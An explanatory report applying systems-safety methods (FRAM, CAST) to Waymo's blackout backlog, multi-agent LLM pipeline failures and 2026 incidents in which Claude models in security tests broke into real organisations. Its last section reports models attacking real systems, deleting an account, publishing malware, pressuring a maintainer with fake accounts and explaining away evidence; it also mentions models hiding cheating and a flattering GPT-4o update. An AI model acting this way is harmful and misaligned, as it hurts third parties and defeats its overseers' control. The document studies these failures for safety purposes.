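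The decision to suspend the service also depended on imprecise information. According to The Voice SF, Waymo's representatives told supervisors in March 2026 that the electricity company's estimates for restoring power had been too optimistic. They also said that Waymo had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. Mayor Daniel Lurie says he phoned Waymo's chief and asked for the cars to leave the road, according to the San Francisco Chronicle's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026).

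Waiting for a reply and letting riders finish their trips are sensible on most days, so Hollnagel would have the analyst first find out how these activities normally go well, then ask why they went badly during the power cut.

### Step three: see how the variations combine

All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene, so the figures in the following examples are invented. Suppose that remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and normally receive 30. A blackout raises demand to 90. After 20 minutes, the number of cars waiting is

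(90 − 60) × 20 = 600,

and a new request has to wait 600 / 60 = 10 minutes. Staff are answering as fast as they ever did, and every car is following its rule.

If demand then falls back to 30 a minute, staff can shorten the queue by 30 cars a minute and clear it in another 20 minutes. This kind of delay may be one reason the city received most reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service.

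Demand does not have to triple for this to happen. Suppose that cars meet 50% more dark junctions, that they request confirmation at a 50% larger share of them, and that staff take 50% longer over each request:

| What changes | Requests a minute | Answers a minute | Cars waiting after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| More dark junctions | 45 | 60 | 0 |
| More cautious cars | 45 | 60 | 0 |
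| Slower answers | 30 | 40 | 0 |
| More dark junctions and more cautious cars | 67.5 | 60 | 150 |
| All three | 67.5 | 40 | 550 |

Each of these changes alone leaves staff with spare capacity, but together the three produce a wait of almost 14 minutes. Hollnagel calls this functional resonance, a noticeable disturbance that emerges when the everyday variations of several functions interact in a way nobody intended.

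The word "resonance" in FRAM is an analogy. Small pushes timed to a swing's motion send it higher and higher, and an engineer can measure the frequency at which this happens. The blackout had no such rhythm, and FRAM has no unit of resonance. Ordinary queue arithmetic explains the wait. Analysts use FRAM to identify which functions belong in that calculation and how they connect.

The examples also assume steady demand, but a waiting car sends no new requests. If each moving car sends a request every 10 minutes and staff answer 60 a minute, they can keep up with 600 moving cars, and the rest of the fleet waits in the queue. With 500 cars, there is no lasting queue. With 800, about 200 are waiting at any time, for 3.3 minutes each, and with 1,600, about 1,000 are waiting, for nearly 17 minutes each. A rule that works for a small fleet can therefore stop working as the fleet grows, unless the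 number of staff grows too. Waymo said after the blackout that it was refining its confirmation rules to match its current scale.

Congestion could make the queue of requests worse. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith observes that some robotaxis were blocking others. If staff answer requests in the order they arrive, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until another car further back in the queue does. Smith suggests that poor handling of excess requests could make delays spiral beyond what a staff shortage alone would cause, though he calls this speculation.

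### Step four: damp the variation

Some of Waymo's changes since the blackout reduce the number of requests. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context, so they request confirmation less often. If this cut demand in the first example from 90 to 45 requests a minute, staff could keep up.

How soon Waymo's staff reduce demand also matters. If they halved it after five minutes, 150 cars would be waiting and the queue would clear in ten more minutes. If they halved it after 20 minutes, clearing the queue would take another 40 minutes. Waymo has added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals.

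Other measures would increase capacity or use it better. In the first example, Waymo would need 50% more staff to keep up with the blackout. At the March hearing, the company said it had improved its ability to add staff during major incidents but gave no numbers, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). SFCTA reports that Waymo was also creating a system for deciding which problems to handle first. Such a system could prioritize cars blocking an ambulance or other robotaxis.

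One supervisor objected that some remote staff work in the Philippines, but moving them to the United States would hardly have shortened a wait of several minutes. Waymo gives the typical one-way network delay as 0.25 seconds for staff abroad and 0.15 seconds for those in the United States.

Another approach is to weaken the coupling between slow replies and traffic. Several companies told Markey's office that their cars are often designed to reach a safer state, typically by pulling off the road, if they cannot get help in time. A car that pulled off the road would still wait for an answer but would not hold up the traffic behind it. However, a car at the front of a junction may have nowhere to pull over.

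Reducing the number of checks could also allow some dangerous crossings that a remote assistant would have stopped. An analyst would need to find out how often this happens before recommending fewer checks. Hollnagel's fourth step includes strengthening useful variation as well as damping harmful variation, so Waymo could keep the checks on ordinary days and relax them when the queue grows.

### What other reviews would have recommended

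A root-cause review would trace the blocked junctions back to the slow replies, the spike in requests, the dark signals and finally the substation fire. A reviewer who went back as far as the fire might recommend better maintenance of the substation, which Waymo does not control. If the reviewer stopped at the spike, the recommendation would be to reduce unnecessary requests. This is a good remedy, and Waymo announced a version of it within three days. A root-cause review might have been enough to prepare for another blackout of the same kind.

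A Swiss cheese review would look at the layers of defence. Remote staff could help if the car's software was unsure. If they were slow, the hotline and recovery crews could step in, and managers could suspend the service. But the blackout weakened several of these layers at once, much as an overloaded day weakened both physicists' checks. It overloaded staff, jammed the streets that crews needed, and cut power to Waymo's facilities. The reviewer would recommend reserve staff, backup power and an independent hotline.

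San Francisco's proposals are mostly of this kind. The city asked the CPUC to require companies to draw up emergency plans in consultation with local agencies, test them in exercises and update them as their fleets grow. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports that Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, wants regulators to demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake.

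Since July 2026, California law has required operators to let emergency crews reach a person by phone within 30 seconds, so a 53-minute call spent mostly on hold would now be a component failure. The backlog still looks like a component interaction accident, because the cars waited as designed and Waymo has not said that the remote staff broke any rule.

FRAM's most distinctive remedy would be to adjust the number of cars on the road to how many requests staff can handle and how much space traffic leaves. This could also help in emergencies that don't involve traffic lights. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that on 4 July 2026, idling robotaxis ran out of battery in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours. Waymo's update for dark signals could not have prevented this, but if fewer robotaxis had been in the gridlock,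 fewer would have run out of charge. An analyst might also have listed battery charge as a resource for driving and noticed that a long jam would drain it, though this is easier to see afterwards.

Waymo seems to have tried such a remedy in November 2026. The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*, an entry in an incident registry, reports that the company said it had reduced its fleet before a storm. Waymo then paused service at about 11 a.m. as streets flooded. The registry mentions only two stuck cars, but a flood is too different from a blackout to show how much the smaller fleet helped.

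Regulators would find such a remedy hard to impose because several agencies share responsibility. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) reports that Lurie asked the state in July 2026 for standards covering major events and emergencies. The following month, CPUC staff approved an expansion of Waymo's service over the objection of San Diego's transit agency, which had cited the San Francisco blackout. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) ruled the objection out of scope, partly because the Department of Motor Vehicles oversees whether the cars can operate safely on public roads. However, the staff had asked Waymo how it would protect riders during major disruptions.

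### FRAM studies of AI systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues, 2026) also applies FRAM to a coding agent that an AI company uses internally. It examines how staff could lose the ability to check, reverse or stop the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm. The company is a generic one reconstructed from public documents.

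Their FRAM analysis suggested that routine variation could gradually make safeguards less independent and less well matched to what the agent can do, even if no single control failed. They also used STPA, Leveson's method for finding hazards in advance, and found that delays in monitoring and intervention could make otherwise valid controls ineffective. The San Francisco cars had a similar problem because a correct reply was of little use to an ambulance crew that had already been waiting behind the car.

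Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that they had no operational data and that other analysts might produce different models. The lack of data is a particular problem for FRAM. An analyst may learn from public documents that a person reviews the agent's code, for example, but not how carefully she reads it at the end of a busy day.

Clinical researchers have used FRAM to study existing work before introducing a machine. *Unwritten rules of healthcare assistance for robotic systems* modelled 28 observed wound-care treatments to help set requirements for a robotic assistant. It argues that designers often work from textbooks and official procedures, while hospital staff adapt their work to the patient and the situation. A robot designed only from textbooks could interfere with those adaptations even if it never malfunctioned. The study is about designing the robot, so it does not show whether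 FRAM would prevent accidents once hospitals used one.

Other researchers have tried to make FRAM more exact. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 20th International Overture Workshop* (2022) combines FRAM diagrams with VDM-SL, a formal language for writing software specifications. The diagrams show which activities influence each other, and the specification adds the detailed steps inside each activity. One of the paper's examples is code review, with and without an automatic style checker.

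The queue calculations for the blackout quantify FRAM more simply, by giving rates to the functions that send and answer requests. A simulation could give rates to all six functions and include the effect of stopped cars on traffic. Researchers would need the request rates that companies keep secret and the durations of the 1,593 stops to calibrate it.

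## Pipelines of several language-model agents

A language-model agent is a language model that works through a task in steps and uses tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to act outside the conversation. Agents that work in a team pass each other instructions and results in ordinary language. Two agents can interpret the same message differently, whereas a robotaxi's request for confirmation has one narrow meaning.

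In a typical pipeline, a planner divides a request into subtasks and gives them to workers, each with its own role and tools. The workers save their results in a shared memory, which may be just a folder of files. A checker reviews the results and approves them or sends them back.

Errors can arise at every hand-over. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) explains that a single agent keeps everything it has done in one running record, but a team has to compress what it knows into messages. A worker's summary may leave out a condition that the next worker needs. One agent may read a file before another has updated it. If an agent's history grows too long for the model, the software cuts part of it and the agent continues without it.

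### Five good stages and a wrong payment

The simplest estimate of a pipeline's reliability multiplies the reliability of its stages. If each of five stages is right 95% of the time, the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the whole pipeline is right

0.95⁵ ≈ 77%

of the time. The assumption of independence matters. If all five stages stumble on the same hard tasks, the pipeline succeeds 95% of the time, and if no two ever stumble on the same task, it succeeds 75% of the time. A checker that catches 80% of the failed runs and has them redone correctly would raise the 77% to about 95%. But a checker that runs on the same model as the workers may misjudge the same tasks, much as one overloaded day made both physicists miss errors.

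This arithmetic counts only agents that make mistakes. Suppose a company tells a pipeline to "pay each supplier the amount due, including 20% tax". One agent reads the invoices and another prepares the payments. An invoice for £1,000 before tax should lead to a payment of £1,200, but the instruction doesn't say which agent should add the tax:

| | Payment agent adds tax | Payment agent does not |
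|---|---|---|
| **Invoice agent adds tax** | £1,440 | £1,200 |
| **Invoice agent does not** | £1,200 | £1,000 |

Both agents add tax because each takes the instruction to apply to its own step. The checker tests only whether every payment has a supplier, a currency and an amount with two decimal places, and it approves them all. The company overpays £120,000 on 500 such invoices.

Either reading gives the right total if the other agent takes the opposite one. Each agent could score 100% in its own tests, and multiplying those scores would predict a perfect pipeline, yet every payment is wrong. This is a component interaction accident, because the checker also did what its specification required. The company could prevent it by specifying which agent adds the tax, or by having the checker compare payments with the original invoices. A more capable agent might notice the ambiguity, but that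 helps only if its role allows it to ask someone.

A similar failure occurred in a deployed product in April 2025, when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, excessively flattering. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recounts the case. The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI said the changes "had looked beneficial individually" but may have produced the flattery together. This case involved one model rather than a team of agents, but judging each change alone has the same weakness as testing each agent alone.

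Incidents in deployed pipelines are harder to study because public databases of AI incidents rely on voluntary reports, which usually leave out sensitive material such as an agent's written reasoning. Most evidence about teams of agents therefore comes from experiments.

### Sorting failed runs into types

In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined transcripts from seven frameworks, software packages for building teams of agents. Expert annotators read failed runs and listed 14 types of failure. Their agreement on how to apply the list reached 0.88, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The collection of annotated runs later grew to 1,642, according to *ToMAS* (2026), a pilot benchmark based on such failures.

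The 14 types of failure fall into three categories. About 44% of the failures involved the design of the system, as when an agent repeated steps or failed to recognize when to stop. About 32% involved misalignment between agents, as when one withheld information or did not ask for clarification. The remaining 24% involved verification, as when a checker tested only superficial properties.

The 32% does not measure the share of interaction accidents. The design category includes both component failures, such as agents disobeying clear instructions, and gaps in the instructions themselves. The tax example would fit all three categories, because the instruction was ambiguous, neither agent asked about it and the checker looked only at format. Counting failures by type can't show that the loss in that example required all three.

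The taxonomy is more useful as a list of weak points to repair, which is how someone applying an epidemiological model would use it. Cemri and colleagues tested changes to how teams of agents were organised, such as clearer roles and a check against the overall goal, and reported that success rose by 9.4% and 15.6%.

Those runs used models that are well over a year old, but research from 2026 finds the same broad problems. *ToMAS* reports that detailed role descriptions reduce design failures, but misalignment between agents persists. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs into 26 specific types. A random sample of 50 runs contained every broad category, but the rarest types, such as an agent misreading a tool's output, appeared only in samples of thousands. A company that reviews 50 of its own failures will probably find the common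 weaknesses and miss some of the rare ones.

*The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compared 11 models from seven providers working alone and in pairs. It traced failures to a breakdown in conversation, in which partners did not establish the shared facts, ask for missing information or use the reply. A simple fix helped, which suggests that the models were capable of the task and that poor reasoning may not explain the failures.

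Capability still makes some difference. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) tested teams of language models on open-ended teamwork, and they averaged about 6% of the available score at every level of difficulty. Gemini 3.1 Pro was among the few models that got beyond the basic achievements, but among models with public weights, larger ones did not consistently do better than smaller ones.

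### How far teams amplify errors

Kim and colleagues measured how a team's structure affects its errors. In the April 2026 revision of their study, they tested nine models on six sets of tasks, in 260 combinations. Every combination used the same tools, prompts and total computing budget, so that only the structure and the model varied. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work alone, and a program joins their answers together without comparing them.
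- In a decentralised team, agents debate until they reach a consensus.
- In a centralised team, a coordinating agent assigns the work and reviews the results.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator and also lets agents exchange some messages directly.

| Structure | Error amplification in transcripts | Average success | Failures compared with a single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
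| Independent | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Hybrid | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates, from the text the agents produced, how much extra work their coordination failures caused. It does not mean that independent teams gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The last column, calculated from the average success rates, shows that independent teams failed 18% more often than a single agent, while the other teams failed about as often as a single agent. Kim and colleagues themselves estimate that failed tasks increased by a factor of roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

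The transcript measure is also hard to interpret. The same study found no coordination failures in independent teams, whose agents never communicate. The measure also did not help predict success once the researchers accounted for other properties of the teams, such as their efficiency. It is safer to conclude that a review step keeps errors from spreading, and that combining unreviewed answers is worse than using one agent.

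Connecting agents reduced some errors but introduced others. Agents in centralised teams overlooked earlier information in 8.3% of cases, compared with 16% to 25% for the baseline. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, can't occur with a single agent. Their rate was 1.8% in centralised teams and 12.4% in hybrid ones.

Success depended more on the task than on how the agents were organised. On financial analysis, a centralised team raised success from 35% to 63%, because agents could study company filings, news and operations in parallel. On planning tasks in the game Minecraft, a centralised team lowered success from 57% to 28%. To craft a wall, for example, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the wall. The team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, although the lookup was instant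 and every agent could already see the inventory.

Kim and colleagues found that extra agents bring little or no benefit once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, and they consider this their most reliable finding. It matters more now that models have improved. On a benchmark of real software repairs, single agents averaged 52%, and every kind of team did worse.

However, the strongest models the researchers tested were from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and every team had to share one agent's budget. The study therefore does not show whether a team of current models with a much larger budget would do better than a single current model. The researchers did check newer models on one web-browsing benchmark, where their predictions of how the structures would compare held up reasonably well.

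### The search for a decisive error

When a run fails, developers want to know which agent caused it. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) turned this into a task that a program could perform. They define the decisive error as the earliest step whose correction would have saved the run:

t* = the smallest t for which correcting step t turns failure into success.

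The Who&When dataset contains failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems, in which human annotators marked the agent and step responsible for each failure. The best automated method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

This is a linear model of accidents, in which the decisive error sets off the events that lead to failure. The definition does avoid a common mistake that *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes as confusing detection with cause. For example, one worker may make a planning error, a second may act reasonably on the result, and a third may reveal the problem when it runs a test. Someone who blamed the last visible error would then blame the test instead of the planning error.

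But the earliest correctable step is not always a meaningful answer. In the tax example, correcting either agent's step would have saved the payments, and the invoice agent's step counts as the decisive error only because it came first. If two workers make separate errors that each ruin the result, correcting only one doesn't fix it, so the run has no decisive error. Zhang and colleagues found that several agents were often at fault and that their annotators sometimes disagreed. Low accuracy may therefore be partly due to questions with no single right answer.

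Newer models find the marked step much more often. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested five of them in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*. The models found the right step in 43% to 52% of short logs, which average nine steps, and in 25% to 39% of logs averaging 29 steps. They were better at naming the agent, and Claude Opus 5 did so correctly for 82% of the long logs. The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 logs, in which the best model would have found the right step in 11 and the worst in seven.

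Some of the improvement comes from better methods rather than better models. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) reached 34% on the same dataset with Qwen2.5-72B, an older open model, by having it repeatedly decide which half of the log contained the error. *Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues) splits the task in two, first identifying the scope of the failure and then the step. Zhang, Wang and colleagues built a dedicated tool, *AgenTracer*, after finding that the reasoning models of the time generally scored below 10%.

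Models may also hold more information about a failure than their answers show. Zheng and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of small open models as they processed the logs. For one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the classifier found the right step in 48% of the short logs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14%. The researchers then strengthened the connection between the parts of the model that seemed to locate the error and the parts that wrote the answer, which raised the accuracy of the model's answers to 30%. All these gains bring programs closer to the step the annotators chose, but they can't help where the loss had several causes.

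### Degrees of responsibility instead of one culprit

Du and Chen's proposal, Audita, allows several agents to be responsible for the same loss. Each agent signs its messages, lists the earlier messages it acted on and states what effect it intends. After a loss, Audita works in three steps:

1. It discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome.
2. It looks for the smallest sets of messages whose removal would have prevented the loss. An omission, such as an order to halt that nobody sent, can also belong to such a set.
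3. It replays the incident with that change, and reports the cause only if the replay avoids the loss or makes it less likely.

The degree of responsibility is

1 / (number of items changed + number of other items held fixed to make the change count).

If changing one message would have prevented the failure, the agent that wrote it has a degree of 1. If two agents each tell a machine to start while a worker is inside, and either command would have started it, preventing the injury would have required removing both commands, so each agent has a degree of 1/2. The degrees don't have to add up to 1. In the tax example, changing either agent's message would have prevented the overpayment, so both agents would have a degree of 1.

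Audita keeps this question separate from blame. An agent is culpable only if it also breached a duty that the operator had registered. Neither agent in the tax example did, so the verdict would be that both were involved and neither was culpable. That is more accurate than blaming the invoice agent, but the company would still have to work out that nobody had assigned the tax.

If the company had registered a duty for the checker to compare payments with invoices, the checker would be culpable too. The choice of duties matters here, as the choice of specification did for the Mars lander. When Du and Chen changed only the standard of duty and kept the causal facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

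They tested Audita on a pipeline in which three agents solved school mathematics problems and another combined their answers. The researchers planted faults in some runs. Of the 145 failures from a single fault, 138 had joint causes, because the combining agent had also failed to carry out a duty that would have stopped the error. The researchers had expected few such cases. They found signs of the same pattern in Who&When. In 58.7% of its logs, an agent with a checking or coordinating role stayed silent through the decisive error, and the annotators blamed a different agent.

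Language models that act as judges also blame agents too readily. Du and Chen gave them simulated accidents for which no agent was at fault, with a prompt that offered "none" as an answer. The judges still named an agent every time, while Audita named none in 300 such cases.

These comparisons somewhat favour Audita, because the correct answers came from the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. All the evidence is from simulations. When the researchers ran a reduced version of Audita on the Who&When logs, which nobody can replay, it did about as well as ordinary judges. Exact replay requires fixed models and settings, so with many commercial models an investigator could only estimate how often a change prevents the loss. Audita also requires a loss that happens at a definite moment, which excludes gradual harms such as a recommender's effect on someone's tastes.

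### Logs that show interactions

Investigators can grade causes or replay a run only if someone kept the right records. Ezell and colleagues divide causes into three groups and link them to the records an investigator needs. System factors include training, standing instructions and the code that connects a model to its tools. Contextual factors include the task, the tools and the information available. Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent observes, understands, decides or acts.

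In one example from Ezell and colleagues, an agent with remote access to a user's computer made unintended changes and left the machine unusable. An activity log would show which commands the agent ran, and its written reasoning might show why. System documentation would show its instructions, and information about its tools would show whether it had more access than the task required. Ezell and colleagues recommend that developers and the companies deploying agents keep such information and give it to investigators on request.

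For a pipeline, investigators also need records of what passed between the agents. The tax example shows what these could reveal:

| Record | What an investigator could learn |
|---|---|
| The exact text each agent received, after any cuts | Whether the payment agent had been told that the figure included tax |
| The earlier messages each agent relied on | Which figure the payment agent had multiplied |
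| Every version of each shared file, with its author and time | Whether the payment agent read the invoice data before a correction |
| The checker's tests as well as its verdict | That approval meant only that the format was correct |
| Model versions, instructions and permissions, with dates | Whether someone had changed one agent's role but not the other's |
| Every tool's response | What to feed back to the agents in a replay with one change |

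Developers often log what an agent sent, but the first row requires a log of the input the next agent received. The two can differ when software shortens a long history, and an investigator who sees only the sent message would conclude that the second agent had ignored it.

Investigators need to treat an agent's written reasoning more cautiously than the other records. Ezell and colleagues cite research in which penalising models for reasoning about how to cheat led them to hide the behaviour. An agent's list of the messages it relied on is also its own account, but investigators can test it by replaying the run without one of those messages.

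Even a complete record of messages misses the effects agents have on each other through other channels. When Du and Chen deliberately moved 31% of coordination outside the recorded channel, Audita attributed no responsibility wrongly, but it failed to detect some of it. Pricing agents are an extreme case, since they influenced each other only through prices and a log of their messages would have been empty. The log also has to include what each agent observed and changed in its environment.

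## AI agents that attacked real systems in security tests: a control-structure analysis

In July 2026, the AI company Anthropic searched the records of 141,006 security tests of its Claude models and found that some models had broken into the computers of real organisations. The tests were supposed to run in a sealed simulation, but it had a live internet connection. The records included the models' written reasoning, so investigators could replay parts of the runs with one detail changed. They concluded that both the models and the connection were at fault. Investigators can analyse both faults together using CAST, the investigation method that Leveson built on STAMP.

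### Four exercises that left the simulation

AI companies test how well a model can hack before they release it. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model gets a fictional scenario and has to retrieve a hidden piece of information, the "flag", from a target machine. Irregular, an outside testing firm, built the exercises in which the incidents happened. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but they did. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two firms. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking so that the tests could measure what they were able to do.

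Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July and a fourth in September:

- Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software on a public site. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model went on to enter a security firm's live database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 could not find its flag, came across a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, and attacked it. This happened in four separate runs. In one of them, the model downloaded user data and deleted an account.
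- An internal research model lost its target when the environment shut the machine down after 24 hours. It searched for the target elsewhere, broke into another organisation's system, and stopped after recognising a real company's name.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise with a command, but the command did not work. It tried to give up seven more times during the run, and also entered a third party's system and read one person's private information.

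### The loss, the hazard and the layers of control

STAMP treats safety as a control problem. A controller acts on a process, receives feedback about it, and relies on a process model, which is the controller's representation of the process's state. The computer at the English reactor controlled the valves and received signals from sensors, but its rule for faults did not account for the catalyst already in the vessel.

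Leveson's 2019 handbook divides a CAST investigation into five steps:

1. Define the system, the loss and the hazard, and record what happened without judging it.
2. Draw the control structure that should have prevented the hazard.
3. Establish what each controller was responsible for, what it did, and why that seemed right at the time.
4. Look for problems that affected the whole structure, such as poor communication.
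5. Recommend changes.

Outside organisations had private data exposed and a user account deleted, and these are the losses in this analysis. A hazard is a system state that leads to a loss if conditions are bad enough, and designers should be able to control it. A suitable hazard here is that a model carrying out an attack exercise can reach systems outside the exercise. The safety constraint is that no such model can reach them.

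On this definition, the hazard existed in every run with an open connection, including those in which the model never used it. The distinction affects how investigators should look for trouble. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the incidents at fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of turns. At exactly that rate, someone who read 1,000 transcripts chosen at random would have a chance of

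1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10%

of seeing even one. An engineer who tried every route from the simulated network to the internet could have found the hazard before the first run.

From top to bottom, the control structure was roughly this:

- **Anthropic's training staff** decide which behaviour to reward and which version of a model to keep. Audits tell them how the model behaves.
- **Anthropic's evaluation staff** write the prompt, choose the safeguards and can stop a test. Transcripts tell them what the model did.
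- **Irregular's engineers** build the simulated network, name its fictional companies and decide what it connects to. They have the network's logs.
- **The test environment** carries out or blocks the model's commands, and starts and stops the target machines.
- **The model** chooses commands and sees their results.

The model is therefore both a controller and something that others control, but a fault tree could represent it only as a part that works or fails.

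### Four kinds of unsafe control action

In both STPA and CAST, the analyst asks how each control action could be unsafe. There are four possibilities, and the 2026 incidents include an example of each:

| Kind of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| A needed action is missing | No prompt told the model which systems were off limits |
| An action is given that creates danger | Staff told the model that it had no internet access when it did |
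| An action comes too early, too late or in the wrong order | Staff first searched the transcripts for internet access in July, six months after the earliest break-in |
| An action stops too soon or lasts too long | The environment ran the research model's target for only 24 hours but let the exercise continue |

Irregular says the instructions in one scenario gave the target's name and its addresses inside the simulated network. This is consistent with the first row, because telling a model where to look does not forbid it to look elsewhere. Irregular treated the addresses as sufficient guidance, and they were sufficient in the vast majority of runs.

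The failed command in the Opus 4.6 run does not appear in the table because the model gave the right instruction and the environment did not carry it out. Leveson's methods cover such cases separately, by checking the path from a controller's decision to its effect. A review of the model's decisions alone would have missed the failed command.

### What each controller believed

The next step in CAST is to compare each controller's process model, meaning what it "believes" about the process it controls, with the facts. "Believes" is used loosely here to cover a person's opinion, a thermostat's reading and a language model's stated reasoning.

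| Controller | What it believed | What was true |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's evaluation staff | The environment was sealed | It was connected to the internet |
| Irregular's engineers | The fictional company's name belonged to nobody | It matched a real domain |
| Mythos 5 | The systems it reached were simulated | They were real |
| Opus 4.7 | A real company had agreed to take part | It had not |
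| Research model | It was inside a sealed copy of the internet, among machines set up for other contestants | The machines belonged to unrelated organisations |
| Early Opus 4.6 | The systems belonged to the exercise | They belonged to a third party |

These errors were connected because Anthropic's staff believed that the environment was sealed and stated this as fact in the prompt. Each model therefore started from the same mistaken assumption as its operators, although it later saw more evidence against that assumption than they had. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the false statement may have led the models to question whether the systems they saw were real.

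### Evidence of a fault in the models

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model doesn't act as its developers intend. It withdrew that judgement in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic says it had relied too much on what the models said they believed. Its new analysis found biased reasoning, in which a model explained away evidence that its surroundings were real, and recklessness, a willingness to risk harm to complete the task.

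The evidence was strongest for Mythos 5. Researchers showed separate copies of the model each result from the run, one at a time, and asked whether the result came from a real system. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system, while the original model's reasoning during the run clearly treated only 1% that way. The comparison exaggerates the gap somewhat, because the copies had to answer a question that the original model often did not address. But in 72% of cases, the original model described the result as part of the simulation.

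The researchers also replayed the run from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to its plan. Evidence that the internet was real raised the share of replays in which the model wrote that it was, or might be, real from about 11% to 88%. The share in which it continued with actions outside the simulation stayed at about 45%, so correcting the stated belief was not enough to change the behaviour. A direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the model from publishing its software by the original route, although in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

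The wrong belief that mattered for Opus 4.7 was about permission. It already recognised that the company was real, and it acted against the company in about 69% of replays without extra proof of this and 67% with it. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and most of the remaining actions were harmless reading. A firm instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

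When researchers replayed the run from the point where the research model had decided to stop, the model stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of cases. This makes its original decision less reassuring than it looked in July. If each further ten actions gave it another independent 5.5% chance of stopping, it would still be attacking after 100 actions in 57% of runs. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might never stop.

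These findings come from Anthropic, which made the models and used other language models to grade many of the results. Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluator, to investigate the same incidents. Irregular says its incident reveals nothing particularly notable about any model's capabilities or behaviour, since most leading models could have exploited such a poorly protected site. This is a good argument about capability, but it does not explain why a model attacked the site.

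A separate test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, supports the finding about behaviour. AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. The model acted outside the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) describes the worst case, in which the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reports no real-world harm.

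*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studied simulated copies of that test. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced behaviour. The behaviour therefore did not require an accidental internet connection.

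Cyber Daily reports that AISI had misconfigured the tasks in the British test so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more transgressive approaches. Some of Anthropic's tests had a similar problem, since the research model and the early Opus 4.6 had lost their targets. So even the evidence for a fault in the models comes partly from faulty tests.

### How CAST holds both findings together

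Under the rule for separating failed parts from failed interactions, Anthropic's incidents involved at least two failed parts, the environment and the model. The environment was supposed to be sealed but was not, and Anthropic believes that sealing it would have prevented all four incidents. A model has no complete specification, but Anthropic's earlier published assessments had already treated biased reasoning and recklessness as misaligned behaviour. If Mythos 5 had stopped when the evidence pointed to real systems, its attack would not have happened.

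These two failures were not independent, so a fault tree could join them with an AND gate but could not correctly multiply their probabilities. The open connection gave the models a way out and also made their instructions false, and the false instructions gave them a reason to dismiss what they found. This interaction between failed parts shows that a loss can involve a component failure and still need a systemic explanation.

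After finding a faulty component, a CAST analyst moves up the control structure and asks why the component had the fault and why nobody had noticed it. Anthropic had trained two versions of Mythos 5. One version's training included some tasks that were impossible for a legitimate reason, and the model earned a reward on them only by accepting failure. The other version's training lacked such tasks and also penalised unnecessary clarifying questions.

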